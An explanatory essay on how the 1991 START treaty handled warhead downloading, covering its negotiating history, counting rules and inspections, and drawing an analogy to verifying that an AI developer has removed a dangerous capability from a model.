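# Verifying that an AI capability has been removed: what START's rules on removing warheads can teach

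## What is warhead downloading, and what would a similar rule ask of an AI developer?

Warhead downloading means removing some of the nuclear warheads from a missile that can carry several, and agreeing to count the missile as carrying the lower number from then on. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in Moscow on July 31, 1991, allowed a limited amount of it. Downloading made the treaty's cuts cheaper, because each side could keep its missiles and silos and remove only some of the warheads. It also left room on the missiles to put the warheads back.

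A government or a treaty could one day require an AI developer to remove a dangerous ability from a model, such as skill at breaking into computer networks, declare that it had done so, and let an outside party check. No known AI law, treaty or company commitment copies START's downloading rule. An AI version is a proposal based on analogy, and the missile record alone cannot show that it would work. From here on, "downloading" refers only to missiles, not to copying computer files.

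### A missile with several warheads

A long-range ballistic missile burns its engines for the first few minutes of flight and then coasts through space. Each weapon it carries comes back through the atmosphere inside a heat-shielded cone called a reentry vehicle. The U.S. Air Force's *Peacekeeper Re-entry Vehicles & Deployment Bus* describes how the Peacekeeper, a large American missile that left service in 2005, carried ten of these cones on a "bus" under a protective shroud. The missile threw off the shroud once it reached space, and the bus then released each cone on a path to its own target.

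The smaller Minuteman III can carry three warheads. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *LGM-30 Minuteman III*, its payload consists of a mounting platform (the reentry vehicle platform), three reentry vehicles, a shroud and "penetration aids", such as decoys, that help the warheads get past defenses. A platform with three mountings can take three reentry vehicles again even if two of the mountings are empty today, so START required the owner of some downloaded missiles to destroy the old platform and fit a new one with fewer mountings.

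START uses separate terms for the object a missile carries and the number counted under the treaty. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Annex on Terms and Their Definitions* explains that "reentry vehicle" names the object, while "warhead" is a unit of account and "is never used to describe a physical object". A missile could therefore count as eight warheads while carrying five reentry vehicles. Most other writing uses "warhead" for both.

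### Why START counted by type

Pifer (2010) pointed out in *New START* that satellites can photograph a silo or a submarine but can't show how many warheads a missile carries. Inspectors can look under a missile's shroud, but checking every missile this way would be slow and intrusive, and a crew could change the load after the inspectors left.

START got around this with an attributed number, a fixed count of warheads for every missile of a given type, regardless of how many a particular missile carried. The Trident D-5, an American submarine-launched missile, counted as eight. Each side calculated the other's total by multiplying the deployed missiles of each type by that type's number and adding up the results. Inspectors then only had to open a sample of missiles and confirm that none carried more than its type allowed.

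For missiles already in service, the two governments wrote the agreed numbers into a shared database. For later types, the attributed number was the largest number of reentry vehicles with which that type had been flight-tested, according to the US government's commentary in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text*. If the bus performed the maneuver for releasing a reentry vehicle without releasing one, that still added one to the count.

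A side could try to game this by testing a powerful missile with a light load. The negotiators answered with a minimum that came from physics. They took 40 percent of the missile's throw-weight (roughly, the weight it can send toward a target), divided by the weight of the lightest reentry vehicle tested on it, and rounded down. The commentary's own example is a missile with a throw-weight of 1,100 kilograms and a cone of 100 kilograms:

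0.40 × 1,100 ÷ 100 = 4.4, which gives at least 4 warheads.

An attributed number of this kind depends more on how many warheads a missile has been shown able to carry than on how many it is carrying, so it is wrong whenever the two differ. Pifer reports that in July 2009 START's rules attributed more than 5,900 warheads to the United States, which had actually deployed about 2,200. This was partly because the United States had removed more warheads than it was credited with removing under the treaty.

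### What downloading saves, and what it leaves open

Downloading also lowers the number of warheads a missile counts as carrying under a treaty. The Federation of American Scientists, in an analysis of the later START II treaty, defines downloading as "reducing the number of warheads attributed to existing missiles". The crew that services a missile can remove warheads from it, but the other side has to agree before the missile counts for less.

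A government would want that agreement because it could then reduce its warhead count without scrapping missiles. START capped each side at 4,900 warheads on ballistic missiles. The United States had 8,210 in September 1990 under the treaty's counting rules, so it had to cut 3,310. Suppose it had 500 Minuteman III missiles, a round figure close to the real force, each counted as carrying three warheads. It could cut 1,000 warheads by reducing each missile's load to one, and keep all 500 missiles. To cut almost as many without downloading, it would have to scrap 333 missiles.

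| | Missiles | Warheads counted | Empty places | Warheads if refilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any cut | 500 | 1,500 | 0 | 1,500 |
| Downloaded to one each | 500 | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| 333 missiles scrapped | 167 | 501 | 0 | 501 |

Downloading alone would cover about 30 percent of the required cut without destroying any missiles or building new ones. The Los Angeles Times' *Bush, Advisers Clear Up U.S. Position on START Pact* explained in June 1991, during the talks, that the other way to have many missiles with few warheads was to design new missiles for that purpose.

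There was also a strategic argument for downloading. An attacker who uses one warhead to destroy a three-warhead missile in its silo makes a net gain of two warheads, while destroying a one-warhead missile brings no net gain. The Los Angeles Times reported that experts on both sides liked the idea of spreading warheads over more missiles because it made a surprise attack less tempting.

The last column of the table holds the objection. A force of 500 downloaded missiles counts the same as a force of 500 missiles that can only ever carry one warhead, yet the first can triple its load and the second cannot. Rapidly exceeding a limit with capacity held in reserve is called breakout. In 1991, according to the Los Angeles Times, downloading might have created as many as 2,000 empty places on each country's missiles, and a side that refilled them could have had up to 40 percent more warheads than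 its adversary. (The percentage fits the ceiling: 2,000 is about 41 percent of 4,900.)

Breakout differs from ordinary cheating because the preparation is legal. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Verification Technologies* (1990), a study for the US Congress, listed missiles with fewer reentry vehicles than they were tested with among the "legal paths to circumvention or preparation for breakout". Until the warheads are put back, an inspector who finds an empty mounting is looking at a missile that complies with the treaty. To use the empty mountings, the owner also needs spare warheads, crews to install them and enough time to finish before the other side reacts.

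Whether such a reserve looks alarming depends on who owns it. In 2010 the United States was about to accept a limit of 1,550 deployed warheads under New START, the successor treaty. It planned to store many of the warheads it removed, and Pifer estimated that it could return to perhaps more than 3,000 deployed warheads within months. He considered this a useful hedge against Russian cheating, but a Russian planner could have seen it as an American breakout capacity.

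### Weights, fine-tuning and capability

An AI model of the kind now in wide use consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that does arithmetic with them. At first the weights do nothing useful. The developer runs the model on enormous quantities of text and other data, while a training procedure repeatedly makes small changes to the weights to improve the output. When someone uses the model, the program turns the request into numbers, combines them with the weights, and turns the result into words, images or instructions to other software.

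Developers don't write most of the model's skills by hand, and the weights aren't labeled. An inspector can count cones on a platform, but no one can yet read a reliable list of everything a model can do from its weights. The weights can also be copied perfectly, so the same model can be on a thousand machines or on a disk in a drawer.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a small amount of data. It usually costs a tiny fraction of what the original training did, and developers use it to make a general model good at a particular job or to train it to refuse certain requests. A developer can also fine-tune a model away from a skill, but someone who has the weights can try to restore that skill with more fine-tuning.

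A rule must define a capability more precisely than "hacking" or "biology". A capability, in this sense, is a class of tasks that a model can perform at a stated level under stated test conditions. For example, a rule might specify that the model finds and exploits a flaw in at least 50 of 100 unfamiliar programs, with a given set of tools and ten hours for each program. The conditions matter as much as the score, because the same weights may do much better with more attempts, better tools or more skillful instructions. A claim that the model cannot do a task therefore means little without a description of how hard the testers tried to get the model to do it.

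START's negotiators faced a milder form of this problem when a country tested a missile with a light load. They could use throw-weight, which sets a physical limit on what a rocket can lift. AI has no comparable accepted formula that uses a model's size or the computation that went into it to set the minimum skill at cyberattack an examiner should assume.

### Three claims inside one declaration

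Under the proposed rule, a developer would make a declared removal, a formal statement of which capability it had removed, from which model and by what method. The counterpart (the state, regulator or other party entitled to check) would have to judge whether the statement was true and how quickly the developer could undo the change.

A developer could lightly fine-tune an old model, give it a new version number and present it as a new model. START restricted a similar move with missiles by counting a missile as a new type only if it differed substantially from every earlier one, for instance by ten percent in length. The Los Angeles Times reported that Moscow had wanted a looser test, under which a slightly altered old missile could pass as a new one with fewer warheads.

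A single declaration of this kind can contain several claims, as a Soviet letter of December 1990 about the SS-N-18 shows. The two governments had agreed to count this submarine missile at seven warheads. According to the commentary at the Federation of American Scientists, Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze assured Secretary of State James Baker that every SS-N-18 now had a front end with three reentry vehicles and that the design made it impossible to carry more. He added that the Soviet Union had destroyed all its seven-warhead front ends and no longer produced them. Baker could have believed the claim about the current load and still doubted that the old front ends were gone.

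A declaration about an AI model can likewise run together three claims, and they need different evidence.

The first is that the capability is not available now, meaning that people who use the model as currently offered cannot get it to do the task. A developer can achieve this by training the model to refuse, adding a filter in front of it or closing off access. This is suppression, because whatever produces the capability is still in the weights. A counterpart can test the claim by giving the model the tasks and checking its outputs.

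A stronger claim is that the model does not have the capability. If that is true, someone who holds the weights and switches off every filter will still fail to draw it out, however skillfully they prompt the model. Some methods of machine unlearning, which try to make a model lose particular knowledge, aim at this. The claim is hard to confirm because an examiner may fail to draw out a capability that the model still has.

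The remaining claim is that the capability cannot be restored quickly. This is measured by the computation, data, skill and time needed to bring the capability back to a stated level. The claim also covers anything the developer has kept. If a copy of the model from before the removal survives on another disk, even a perfect erasure from the named model delays restoration very little. The comparison with missiles understates this danger. To refill 500 downloaded Minuteman IIIs, crews would have to install 1,000 reentry vehicles at 500 separate silos, whereas a company could put its old weights back into service with a software change.

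Arms control has a test for what counts as "quickly". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, the United States has judged a treaty effectively verifiable if it could detect militarily significant violations "in time to respond". To apply this test to AI, let *T* be the time a developer needs to restore the capability, *d* the time the counterpart needs to notice that restoration has begun, and *r* the time the counterpart then needs to respond. The removal gives real protection only if *T* is greater than *d* + *r*. If restoring takes 90 days, noticing takes 30 and responding takes 45, the counterpart has 15 days to spare. If a few days of fine-tuning could restore the capability, the counterpart would notice only after the developer had finished.

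Almost any combination of the three claims can be true. A filter can make the first true and leave the other two false. An edit to the weights might make the first two true but leave the third false, if a modest amount of fine-tuning restores the capability. The third could be true without the second if the only copy of the weights sat on machines that the developer and the counterpart controlled jointly. The capability might then remain in the file, but the developer would have no fast way to use it.

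## What did the 1991 negotiators agree that removing warheads meant?

START dealt with downloading in a single paragraph, Article III, paragraph 5. Each side could lower the number of warheads attributed to a few missile types, by up to 1,250 in all, and on some of those missiles it had to replace the reentry vehicle platform. The two governments agreed on detailed counting rules but settled very little about the hardware. Letters and telegrams from the last eight months of bargaining show how they arrived at the numbers and suggest why they paid less attention to the hardware.

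### The numbers of 1987 and the SS-N-18

At a summit in Washington in December 1987, the two governments agreed how many warheads to attribute to each type of missile then in service. The numbers were a compromise. In his June 1991 *Letter From President Bush to Soviet President Gorbachev*, Bush recalled that the United States had worried before the summit about how many warheads two Soviet missiles, the SS-18 and the SS-N-23, could carry. He assumed that Moscow had been similarly worried about the American Peacekeeper and Trident D-5.

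The SS-N-18, a Soviet submarine missile, was the first whose warhead count came into question. Moscow had declared seven warheads per missile in 1987, but the data it later handed over in Geneva, describing its forces as of September 1, 1990, listed three. Baker raised the change with Shevardnadze in Houston in December 1990, and Shevardnadze replied with his written assurance about the destroyed front ends.

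Shevardnadze explained in *Letter From Soviet Foreign Minister Shevardnadze to Secretary of State Baker* that the Soviet Union had tested the missile with both a seven-warhead and a three-warhead front end. About three quarters of the deployed missiles had the three-warhead version. Moscow had still declared seven warheads for each, because the negotiators were counting the most a missile had carried in tests. It then replaced the remaining seven-warhead front ends and fired the last of them in a test in August 1990.

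Shevardnadze added that the missile's throw-weight had not changed, so the rocket could lift as much as before. Only the new front end and the absence of old ones prevented a return to seven warheads. He told Baker that American inspectors would be able to see that the new design had no room for more than three. He offered no comparable way to confirm his assurance that every old front end was gone.

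Gorbachev later wrote, in *Letter From Soviet President Gorbachev to President Bush*, that 256 warheads had actually been removed, four from each of 64 SS-N-18 missiles. The other SS-N-18s had already been carrying three warheads each.

### The offer at Houston

At Houston, the ministers also discussed downloading other missiles. State Department historians found no record of the START conversations there, according to the source notes in the Office of the Historian's *Chapter 6, June–December 1990*. The terms of the Soviet offer therefore come from what both sides wrote six months later. Under the offer, each country could download two types of missile, by up to five warheads per missile and 1,250 in all. In addition to this, the Soviet Union would count each of its SS-N-18s as carrying three warheads.

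The two sides later disagreed about whether they had reached a deal in Houston. Shevardnadze wrote on December 30 that the matter "can be considered agreed upon", and Gorbachev referred to a Houston agreement, but James Timbie, a State Department official, called it a Soviet proposal.

On December 19, Washington sent its Geneva negotiators new instructions that covered throw-weight, new missile types and bombers but not downloading (Office of the Historian, *Telegram From the Department of State to the Delegation*, 1990). The omission fits Timbie's version but is weak evidence for it, because Washington sent some guidance in separate cables.

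### Two letters in June 1991

By June 1991 downloading was one of three disputes holding up the treaty. The others were how to define a new missile type and "data denial", which meant preventing the other side from reading the measurements a missile transmits during a test flight. In *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*, Bush's national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft (1991), recommended moving toward the Soviet position on new types and giving Moscow more latitude on data denial, while "holding firm on missile downloading". He thought the Soviets were more likely to make a counter-offer than to accept.

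The Los Angeles Times reported on June 8, 1991, that Bush's advisers had been divided over the START talks, with Scowcroft arguing for tougher limits and Baker for more flexibility. It said the administration had reached a compromise on the evening of June 5. Bush chaired a National Security Council meeting the next afternoon. Historians have found no minutes of the meeting, so it is unclear what Scowcroft and Baker each gave up. The letter that followed was strict on downloading.

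Baker delivered the letter in Geneva on June 7 to Alexander Bessmertnykh, who had succeeded Shevardnadze as foreign minister. Bush accepted that downloading could spare both sides the "wasteful scrapping of current missiles", but he objected that either side could easily put the warheads back, so its total might rise quickly and unpredictably.

Bush proposed that each side download one type of missile. The United States would take one or two warheads off its three-warhead Minuteman missiles, and the Soviet Union would count each of its SS-N-18s as carrying three warheads instead of seven. He considered the two reductions roughly equal. Any further downloading would need a new agreement after the treaty came into force.

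Gorbachev's reply reached Washington at midnight on June 15. He reminded Bush that the Americans had been the first to propose downloading. The two presidents had agreed in June 1990 that later talks should reduce the concentration of warheads on missiles, so he saw no sense in banning a step both countries would soon have to take. He added that a ban would push both countries into needless spending on new missiles with fewer warheads.

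To reduce the danger of re-arming, Gorbachev suggested that the owner fit missiles with new platforms that could not carry the old load, as the Soviet Union had done with the SS-N-18. He also argued that putting warheads back would take more time and work than equipping America's 95 B-1B bombers with nuclear cruise missiles. Each bomber could carry 20 of these, or 1,900 in all, and the two sides had agreed at Houston not to count the B-1B as a carrier of such missiles. Neither president estimated how long it would take to re-arm a missile, although their disagreement depended on it.

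Gorbachev then proposed lower limits than the Houston terms. Each side could remove warheads from two types of missile, up to four per missile and 750 in all, and would have to fit a new platform to any missile that lost more than two. These limits would not cover the Minuteman III or the SS-N-18. The United States could cut every Minuteman III to two warheads or one, removing up to 1,000 warheads by his estimate, as long as it installed new platforms and destroyed the old ones.

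Timbie gave the American reaction in a June 16 commentary, which appears in the Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1991). Because the total of 750 excluded the Minuteman III, the United States could have removed as many as 1,750 warheads (1,000 plus 750), even though the total looked smaller than the one offered at Houston. Timbie complained that Gorbachev was expanding American rights, when Washington wanted to cut back Soviet ones.

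He also objected to the new platforms, which the United States had rejected before because it planned to take warheads off its missiles and leave the platforms as they were. It did not plan to remove more than two warheads from any missile, so Gorbachev's general rule would not have affected it, but the special condition for the Minuteman III would have.

### The July compromise

On July 11, Bessmertnykh brought new proposals to Washington on the other two disputes. The Los Angeles Times reported that Baker welcomed them but still called downloading "a problem area". The two sides settled the downloading issue within days. On July 18, a member of the American delegation in Geneva congratulated colleagues on the previous week's "dramatic breakthroughs" (Office of the Historian, *Telegram From the Delegation to the Nuclear and Space Talks in Geneva*, 1991).

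A former American arms control official gave a less flattering account in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs*. He recalled that Bush had written to Gorbachev shortly before the July talks and revealed the American "bottom line" on each major issue, which dismayed the negotiators in Geneva. The official had already left the government by then and was unhappy about how it had treated him.

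Neither of these accounts gives the terms on downloading, but the offers and the final treaty show where each side moved.

| | Types each side could download | Most warheads removed per missile | Total for each side | Treatment of the SS-N-18 and Minuteman III |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet offer at Houston, December 1990 | Two | 5 | 1,250 | SS-N-18 outside the total |
| Bush, June 7, 1991 | One | 4 for the SS-N-18, 2 for the Minuteman III | No separate figure | The only two types allowed |
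| Gorbachev, June 15, 1991 | Two | 4 | 750 | Both outside the total |
| Treaty, July 31, 1991 | Two, plus the Minuteman III or SS-N-18 | 4 | 1,250, with at most 500 from the two other types | Both inside the total |

The Soviet Union kept the right to download two more types, and the total returned to the Houston figure. The United States got the SS-N-18 counted inside that total, as Bush had wanted, and a limit of 500 on everything except the two special cases. But it gave way on platforms. The treaty required new platforms for the Minuteman III, six weeks after Timbie had written that Washington had no plans for them.

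### Article III, paragraph 5

The Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet* allows each side to reduce the number of warheads attributed to existing missile types by a total of up to 1,250 "at any one time". The limit applies to the reductions in force on a given day, so a side that scraps some of its downloaded missiles regains the part of the allowance they were using.

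Subparagraph (a) sets out how to add up the 1,250. The American total consists of the reductions on the Minuteman III and on no more than two other types. The Soviet total is four times the number of deployed SS-N-18s, plus the reductions on no more than two other types.

Under the Soviet formula, the allowance measured the change in a missile's declared number of warheads, not how many warheads technicians had actually removed. The treaty's database already listed the SS-N-18 at three warheads, and the Soviet Union could not reduce it further. Yet each deployed SS-N-18 still used up four warheads of the allowance, even if it had never carried seven. For example, a force of 200 such missiles would use up 800, about three times the 256 warheads that Gorbachev said had been removed.

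Subparagraph (b) deals with the Minuteman III. If the United States cut 500 of these missiles from three warheads to one, it would use most of its allowance:

500 × (3 − 1) = 1,000 warheads, leaving 250 of the 1,250.

It could spend the remaining 250 on two other types. If it instead cut each Minuteman III to two warheads, it would use 500 and have 750 left, but it could spend only 500 of those, because subparagraph (c) limits the other types to 500 between them. With *M* standing for the warheads removed from the Minuteman III, the most that the United States could remove altogether was:

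*M* + the smaller of 500 and (1,250 − *M*).

This gives 1,250 when *M* is 1,000, but only 1,000 when *M* is 500. If the United States downloaded no warheads from the Minuteman III, it could download only 500 in total. To reach the full 1,250, it had to download at least 750 from the Minuteman III, the missile Bush had named in his letter.

Three conditions applied to the Minuteman III. All Minuteman IIIs at the same base had to have the same attributed number of warheads. The United States had to finish removing warheads by December 2001, seven years after the treaty entered into force, which the Office of the Historian dates to December 5, 1994. It also had to destroy and replace the platform of every downloaded Minuteman III, even if it had removed only one warhead.

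Subparagraph (c) has six rules for the other types:

- A side may remove no more than 500 warheads from them at any one time.
- Once it has downloaded two types, it may not move on to another.
- It may reduce a missile by at most four warheads below the number that applied when the two presidents signed the treaty.
- Land-based missiles of one type may not have different attributed numbers at the same base.
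- Submarine missiles of one type may not have different attributed numbers at bases on the same ocean.
- If a missile loses more than two warheads, the owner must destroy its platform and fit a new one.

The limit of 500 applies to the current total. According to the US government's commentary at the Federation of American Scientists, a side that retires some of its downloaded missiles can download more missiles of the same two types, up to the limit, but not missiles of a third type.

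The rules on bases and oceans were an American idea that the Soviet side had accepted at Houston. With them, an inspector visiting a base would need only one number for each type of missile there. The rules also made downloading less flexible. The commentary gives the example of the SS-N-23, which the Soviet Union deployed at bases on only one ocean. If it wanted to download any of these missiles, it had to download them all.

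This could prevent a side from using all of its allowance. Suppose the United States had 250 warheads of its allowance left after downloading the Minuteman III, and it based 200 submarine missiles of one type in the Atlantic. It could take one warhead off each missile, for a total of 200. Taking two off each would remove 400, which is over the allowance, and it could not download just half of the missiles.

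Subparagraph (d) limits the number of warheads attributed to new missiles. If a side downloads a land-based type under subparagraph (c), it may not attribute more warheads to any new land-based type than the lowest number it has assigned through such downloading. A similar limit applies to submarine missiles. In the commentary's example, a country that has reduced a land-based missile to six warheads can't deploy a new one that counts as more than six. The limit made it harder to use downloading to free up warheads for a new, heavily loaded missile.

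The Minuteman III and SS-N-18 did not trigger this limit, because the treaty covered them outside subparagraph (c). So the United States could reduce the Minuteman III to one warhead and still deploy a new missile with several warheads.

A separate clause, in Article V, bars any reduction in the number of warheads attributed to a "heavy" land-based missile. Only the Soviet Union had missiles in this class, which carried the largest load. In September 1990 it had 308 of them, each counted as ten warheads. The treaty required it to cut the force to 154 missiles and 1,540 warheads. Without the ban, it might have kept more of the missiles with fewer warheads on each, and held the empty places in reserve.

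### Keeping the attributed numbers honest

Article V forbids raising the number of warheads attributed to a missile. Without that rule, a limit on reductions would mean little, because the owner could reverse them later. The article also forbids deploying or flight-testing a missile with more reentry vehicles than its attributed number. Once the United States had reduced a Minuteman III to one warhead, uploading (putting the removed warheads back) would break the treaty even if the total stayed far below 4,900. The ban on testing would also keep the owner from practicing with the old load.

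Some missiles needed exceptions. The two governments wrote 38 agreed statements into an annex. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Annex on Agreed Statements*, written by American officials, describes the annex as legally binding. One statement covers the Soviet SS-11. Some SS-11s carried three reentry vehicles but could not aim them at separate targets, so the treaty counted each SS-11 as carrying one warhead.

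Britain's purchase of the Trident D-5, also known as the Trident II, from the United States raised a different problem. American negotiators told the Soviet side that Britain could test and deploy the missile with any number of warheads without changing the number the treaty attributed to the American missile. They agreed to treat any launch from American soil as American and subject to the treaty's limits on reentry vehicles, but those limits would not apply to launches from British submarines. The Soviet side accepted these assurances, although a British test might show that the D-5 could carry more warheads than the treaty attributed to it.

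The 1987 list didn't cover new types of missile, so for these the treaty relied on flight tests, with the 40 percent rule setting a minimum. The US commentary explains the 40 percent figure. Reentry vehicles take up roughly half of a modern missile's throw-weight, and the rest goes to fuel, guidance equipment and the mechanism that releases the vehicles. A 50 percent rule would have raised the minimum in the commentary's worked example from four warheads to five. The Soviet Union insisted on 40 percent because some of its missiles were less efficient and might otherwise have counted as carrying more warheads than they could. The rule stopped either side from declaring an absurdly low number, but it could still undercount the warheads an efficient missile could carry.

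The 40 percent rule did not automatically apply to a new missile whose front section had a fundamentally new design and carried several reentry vehicles. The two sides would have to decide the matter in the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission, the body the treaty set up for such questions. Until they agreed, the missile would count as carrying the largest number of reentry vehicles in any of its flight tests. To limit this exception, the treaty allowed each side no more than two such types.

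### When is a missile new?

A country could download only existing types, within the limits of paragraph 5. A new type got its own attributed number and did not count toward the 1,250 limit on downloading, so a slightly altered missile that passed as new would escape the downloading rules. Bush warned Gorbachev that a definition of a new type that was easy to meet would leave "a clear path to evade START limits".

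In December 1990, the Soviet side had proposed using the definition of a new type of missile from SALT II, an earlier arms control treaty. A 5 percent change in a missile's length, diameter, launch weight or throw-weight would have made it a new type. American negotiators did not want throw-weight included because they thought it had led to ambiguities and disputes about compliance under SALT II.

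Gorbachev warned against making the definition too strict. A country might modernize a missile to lift much more while keeping its size, fuel and number of stages about the same. If the missile still counted as an existing type, it would keep its old attributed number of warheads and the 40 percent rule would not apply. Suppose a missile counted as six warheads and its owner raised its throw-weight by 29 percent, just short of Bush's proposed threshold of 30 percent. It could then lift the equivalent of 7.7 warheads of the same weight, enough for one more with some capacity left over. Timbie called Gorbachev's argument "spurious", but the arithmetic is sound. The treaty would still have forbidden the owner to load the extra warhead, so the increase would have added to the owner's capacity for breakout.

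American negotiators had a similar fear about the Soviet Union's largest missiles. The Los Angeles Times reported on June 21, 1991, that they wanted to stop the Soviet Union from passing off a new heavy missile as a modernized old one. A definition of a new missile that was too strict or too loose could help a country evade the treaty, depending on whether the rules for old or new missiles suited it better.

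By then the two sides were arguing mostly about how much a missile's throw-weight had to increase for the missile to count as new. Bush had offered to treat a missile as new if its throw-weight was at least 30 percent higher than its predecessor's and the length of its first stage differed by at least 5 percent. Gorbachev accepted the change in length but proposed 15 percent for throw-weight. Timbie thought the United States needed at least 20 to 25 percent. In the final treaty, a 21 percent increase in throw-weight combined with a 5 percent change in first-stage length was one of several ways for a missile to qualify as new.

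The length requirement addressed an American worry about verification. The other side has to estimate throw-weight from a missile's performance, but it can measure the length of a first stage. The final test therefore required both a change in throw-weight, which affected how many warheads a missile could carry, and a change in length, which an inspector could check more directly.

### The platform that nobody defined

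The negotiators treated the reentry vehicle platform very differently. It was the only hardware in paragraph 5 that an owner had to destroy, and Gorbachev had offered its replacement as the way to make downloading irreversible. According to the US commentary at the Federation of American Scientists, the treaty does not define "reentry vehicle platform", and the negotiators never tried to agree in more detail on what the owner had to destroy. Each side could decide for itself, taking into account its missile's design. The commentary adds that "there are no verification measures associated with the destruction".

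An owner could therefore take "platform" to mean the whole structure that held the reentry vehicles, or perhaps only a plate or some brackets. To put the warheads back, the owner would first have to replace whatever had been destroyed. That might mean restarting a production line for a large, specialized structure, while a workshop might replace simple brackets in a few days. The other side had no basis in the treaty text for insisting on the more demanding reading.

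The text also left out part of Gorbachev's proposal. He had proposed new platforms designed so that they could not hold the previous number of warheads, and said that those on the Minuteman III should hold only one or two. Paragraph 5 requires the owner to install a "new reentry vehicle platform" but sets no limit on how many reentry vehicles it may hold. The purpose was clearly to reduce the number of mountings, but a new platform with three would arguably have met the literal wording, provided that the missile carried no more than its attributed number of warheads.

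For other weapons, the negotiators went into much more detail. In December 1990 the United States proposed a way to show that B-1B bombers could not carry long-range nuclear cruise missiles. A bulkhead inside the bomb bay would keep the missiles from fitting. Workers would cover all but two of the attachment points for external missiles, using a process equivalent to welding. Inspectors could look at each aircraft, and the special equipment for moving the bulkhead could not be kept at the bomber's base. Paragraph 5 did not specify what the owner of a platform had to change, how the other side could check the change, or which tools for reversing it had to be kept elsewhere.

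One possible reason is that each side preferred not to show its designs to the other. Another is that the United States had never wanted the requirement, so it had little reason to make it more demanding for its own Minuteman IIIs. The surviving documents don't establish the reason.

The negotiators were also short of time. The American who wrote from Geneva on July 18 had wanted at least four weeks' notice of the signing date and got about half that. "We will finish the treaty improperly", he predicted. The Soviet delegation still had no new instructions and knew about the agreements reached in Washington only from what the Americans had told it. He also reported that the protocol on converting and eliminating weapons, the most natural place for detailed steps on destroying platforms, was already complete and printed on treaty paper. The negotiators could have reopened it, but only minor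 fixes were expected.

The treaty also let the owner keep the removed warheads in storage, ready to go back on the same missiles. The American legal analysis reproduced in *START I* notes, in a passage on eliminating missiles, that no provision of the treaty restricts what an owner does with reentry vehicles after removing them. A country that downloaded 500 Minuteman IIIs to one warhead each could lawfully store all 1,000 reentry vehicles it had removed.

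An outsider could work out from the treaty alone how many warheads a side was allowed to remove, from how many missile types and at which bases. The rules for numbers had few gaps, and where the negotiators foresaw a dispute, they usually named a body to resolve it. But the outsider could not tell which part of the missile the owner had to destroy, how many reentry vehicles its replacement could hold or how long it would take to restore the old load. Bush had wanted to limit downloading because warheads could be put back quickly. The treaty addressed this concern mainly by limiting how many warheads a side could remove, so how quickly they could be put back depended largely on the hardware the owner chose.

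## How were reduced warhead loads inspected, and were they later reversed?

On each visit, START's inspectors looked at the front end of one missile for up to 15 minutes to confirm that it carried no more reentry vehicles than the number the treaty attributed to it. They could not confirm that the missile was unable to carry more, or check the hardware that determined how quickly its owner could re-arm it. The treaty let the owner cover the platform that held the reentry vehicles. Later treaties made it easier to put removed warheads back. The last of them, New START, expired in February 2026, and it is unclear whether the United States or Russia has put warheads back since then.

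The Soviet Union dissolved before inspections began. In May 1992, Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine jointly took over its START obligations (Senate Intelligence Committee, *Capability of the United States to Monitor Compliance with the START Treaty*, 1992).

### Ten missiles a year

Each side could carry out ten reentry vehicle inspections a year, starting in May 1995, 165 days after the treaty entered into force. According to the US government's commentary in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities*, a side could visit any one base at most twice a year and inspect only one missile per visit. If a country downloaded some of its missiles, the other side got no extra inspections.

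Inspecting ten missiles a year could expose large-scale cheating, even though the sample is small. Suppose a country with 500 downloaded missiles secretly put two warheads back on half of them, adding 500 warheads. If inspectors chose ten missiles at random, the chance that they would miss every overloaded one is about 1 in 1,000 (0.5 to the tenth power). If all the missiles were at three bases, the limit of two visits per base would allow only six inspections, and the chance would rise to about 1.6 percent. If the country cheated on only 1 missile in 100, ten inspections would miss it about 90 percent of the time, but it would gain only ten warheads.

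These odds depend on surprise. Under the U.S. State Department's *Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities*, the inspecting side gave at least 16 hours' notice before its team landed, listing the inspectors and their arrival time but not the base. The team named the base between 4 and 24 hours after landing, so the host knew an inspection was coming at least 20 hours before it learned where.

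Once the team had named a base, the host had to stop most work on the missiles there. According to the commentary at the Federation of American Scientists, it could not open any closed silo door or submarine hatch. If one was already open, the host could not start removing the missile or change its front section. Missile submarines had to stay within five kilometers of the base and out of dry dock. The host could still deal with an emergency, but the inspecting side could then cancel the visit without it counting against its quota.

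Once a base was named, the host had nine hours to bring the team there and one more for briefings. An escort then gave the team leader a diagram of the base's silos, and the leader chose a silo in writing. The host had up to eight hours to drive the team to it, so the team could arrive as late as 18 hours after the base was named. To remove extra warheads in that time, a crew would have had to open a silo that it was forbidden to open, perhaps while a satellite was overhead.

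The team could also send up to four inspectors to a silo the host had declared empty. If they found a missile in it, they could inspect that missile too, and it did not count toward the ten.

### Fifteen minutes at the missile

The U.S. State Department's *Procedures for Reentry Vehicle Inspections* describes what happened next. For a missile in a silo, when the crew took the front section elsewhere for viewing, the steps were:

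1. The inspectors confirmed that they were at the right silo, using a satellite navigation receiver.
2. They watched from no more than 50 meters away as the crew opened the silo. The host had to show that no vehicle or container entering or leaving the area held a reentry vehicle.
3. The crew lifted off the missile's front section. Two inspectors could look into the silo for up to one minute to check that the whole section had come off.
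4. The crew moved the front section to a vehicle or building that the inspectors had already searched. The inspectors kept the vehicle in sight on the way.
5. The crew removed the shroud and put covers on the reentry vehicles. It could do this out of the inspectors' sight, but if it worked in a building, they could watch or seal every exit.
6. The inspectors looked at the covered front section for up to 15 minutes, from no more than five meters away.
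7. If the crew had prepared the front section out of sight, the inspectors could then search the area again, including the space under the shroud, for reentry vehicles that the crew might have taken off.

Representatives of both sides then signed a report. In it, the inspectors recorded, as a yes or no, whether the front section held more reentry vehicles than the missile's attributed number. The report could contain only facts, partly because the United States held that governments, not inspectors in the field, should judge compliance.

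START's inspections were a limited, yes-or-no check. As the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* points out, they verified only that a missile did not carry more warheads than the maximum for its type.

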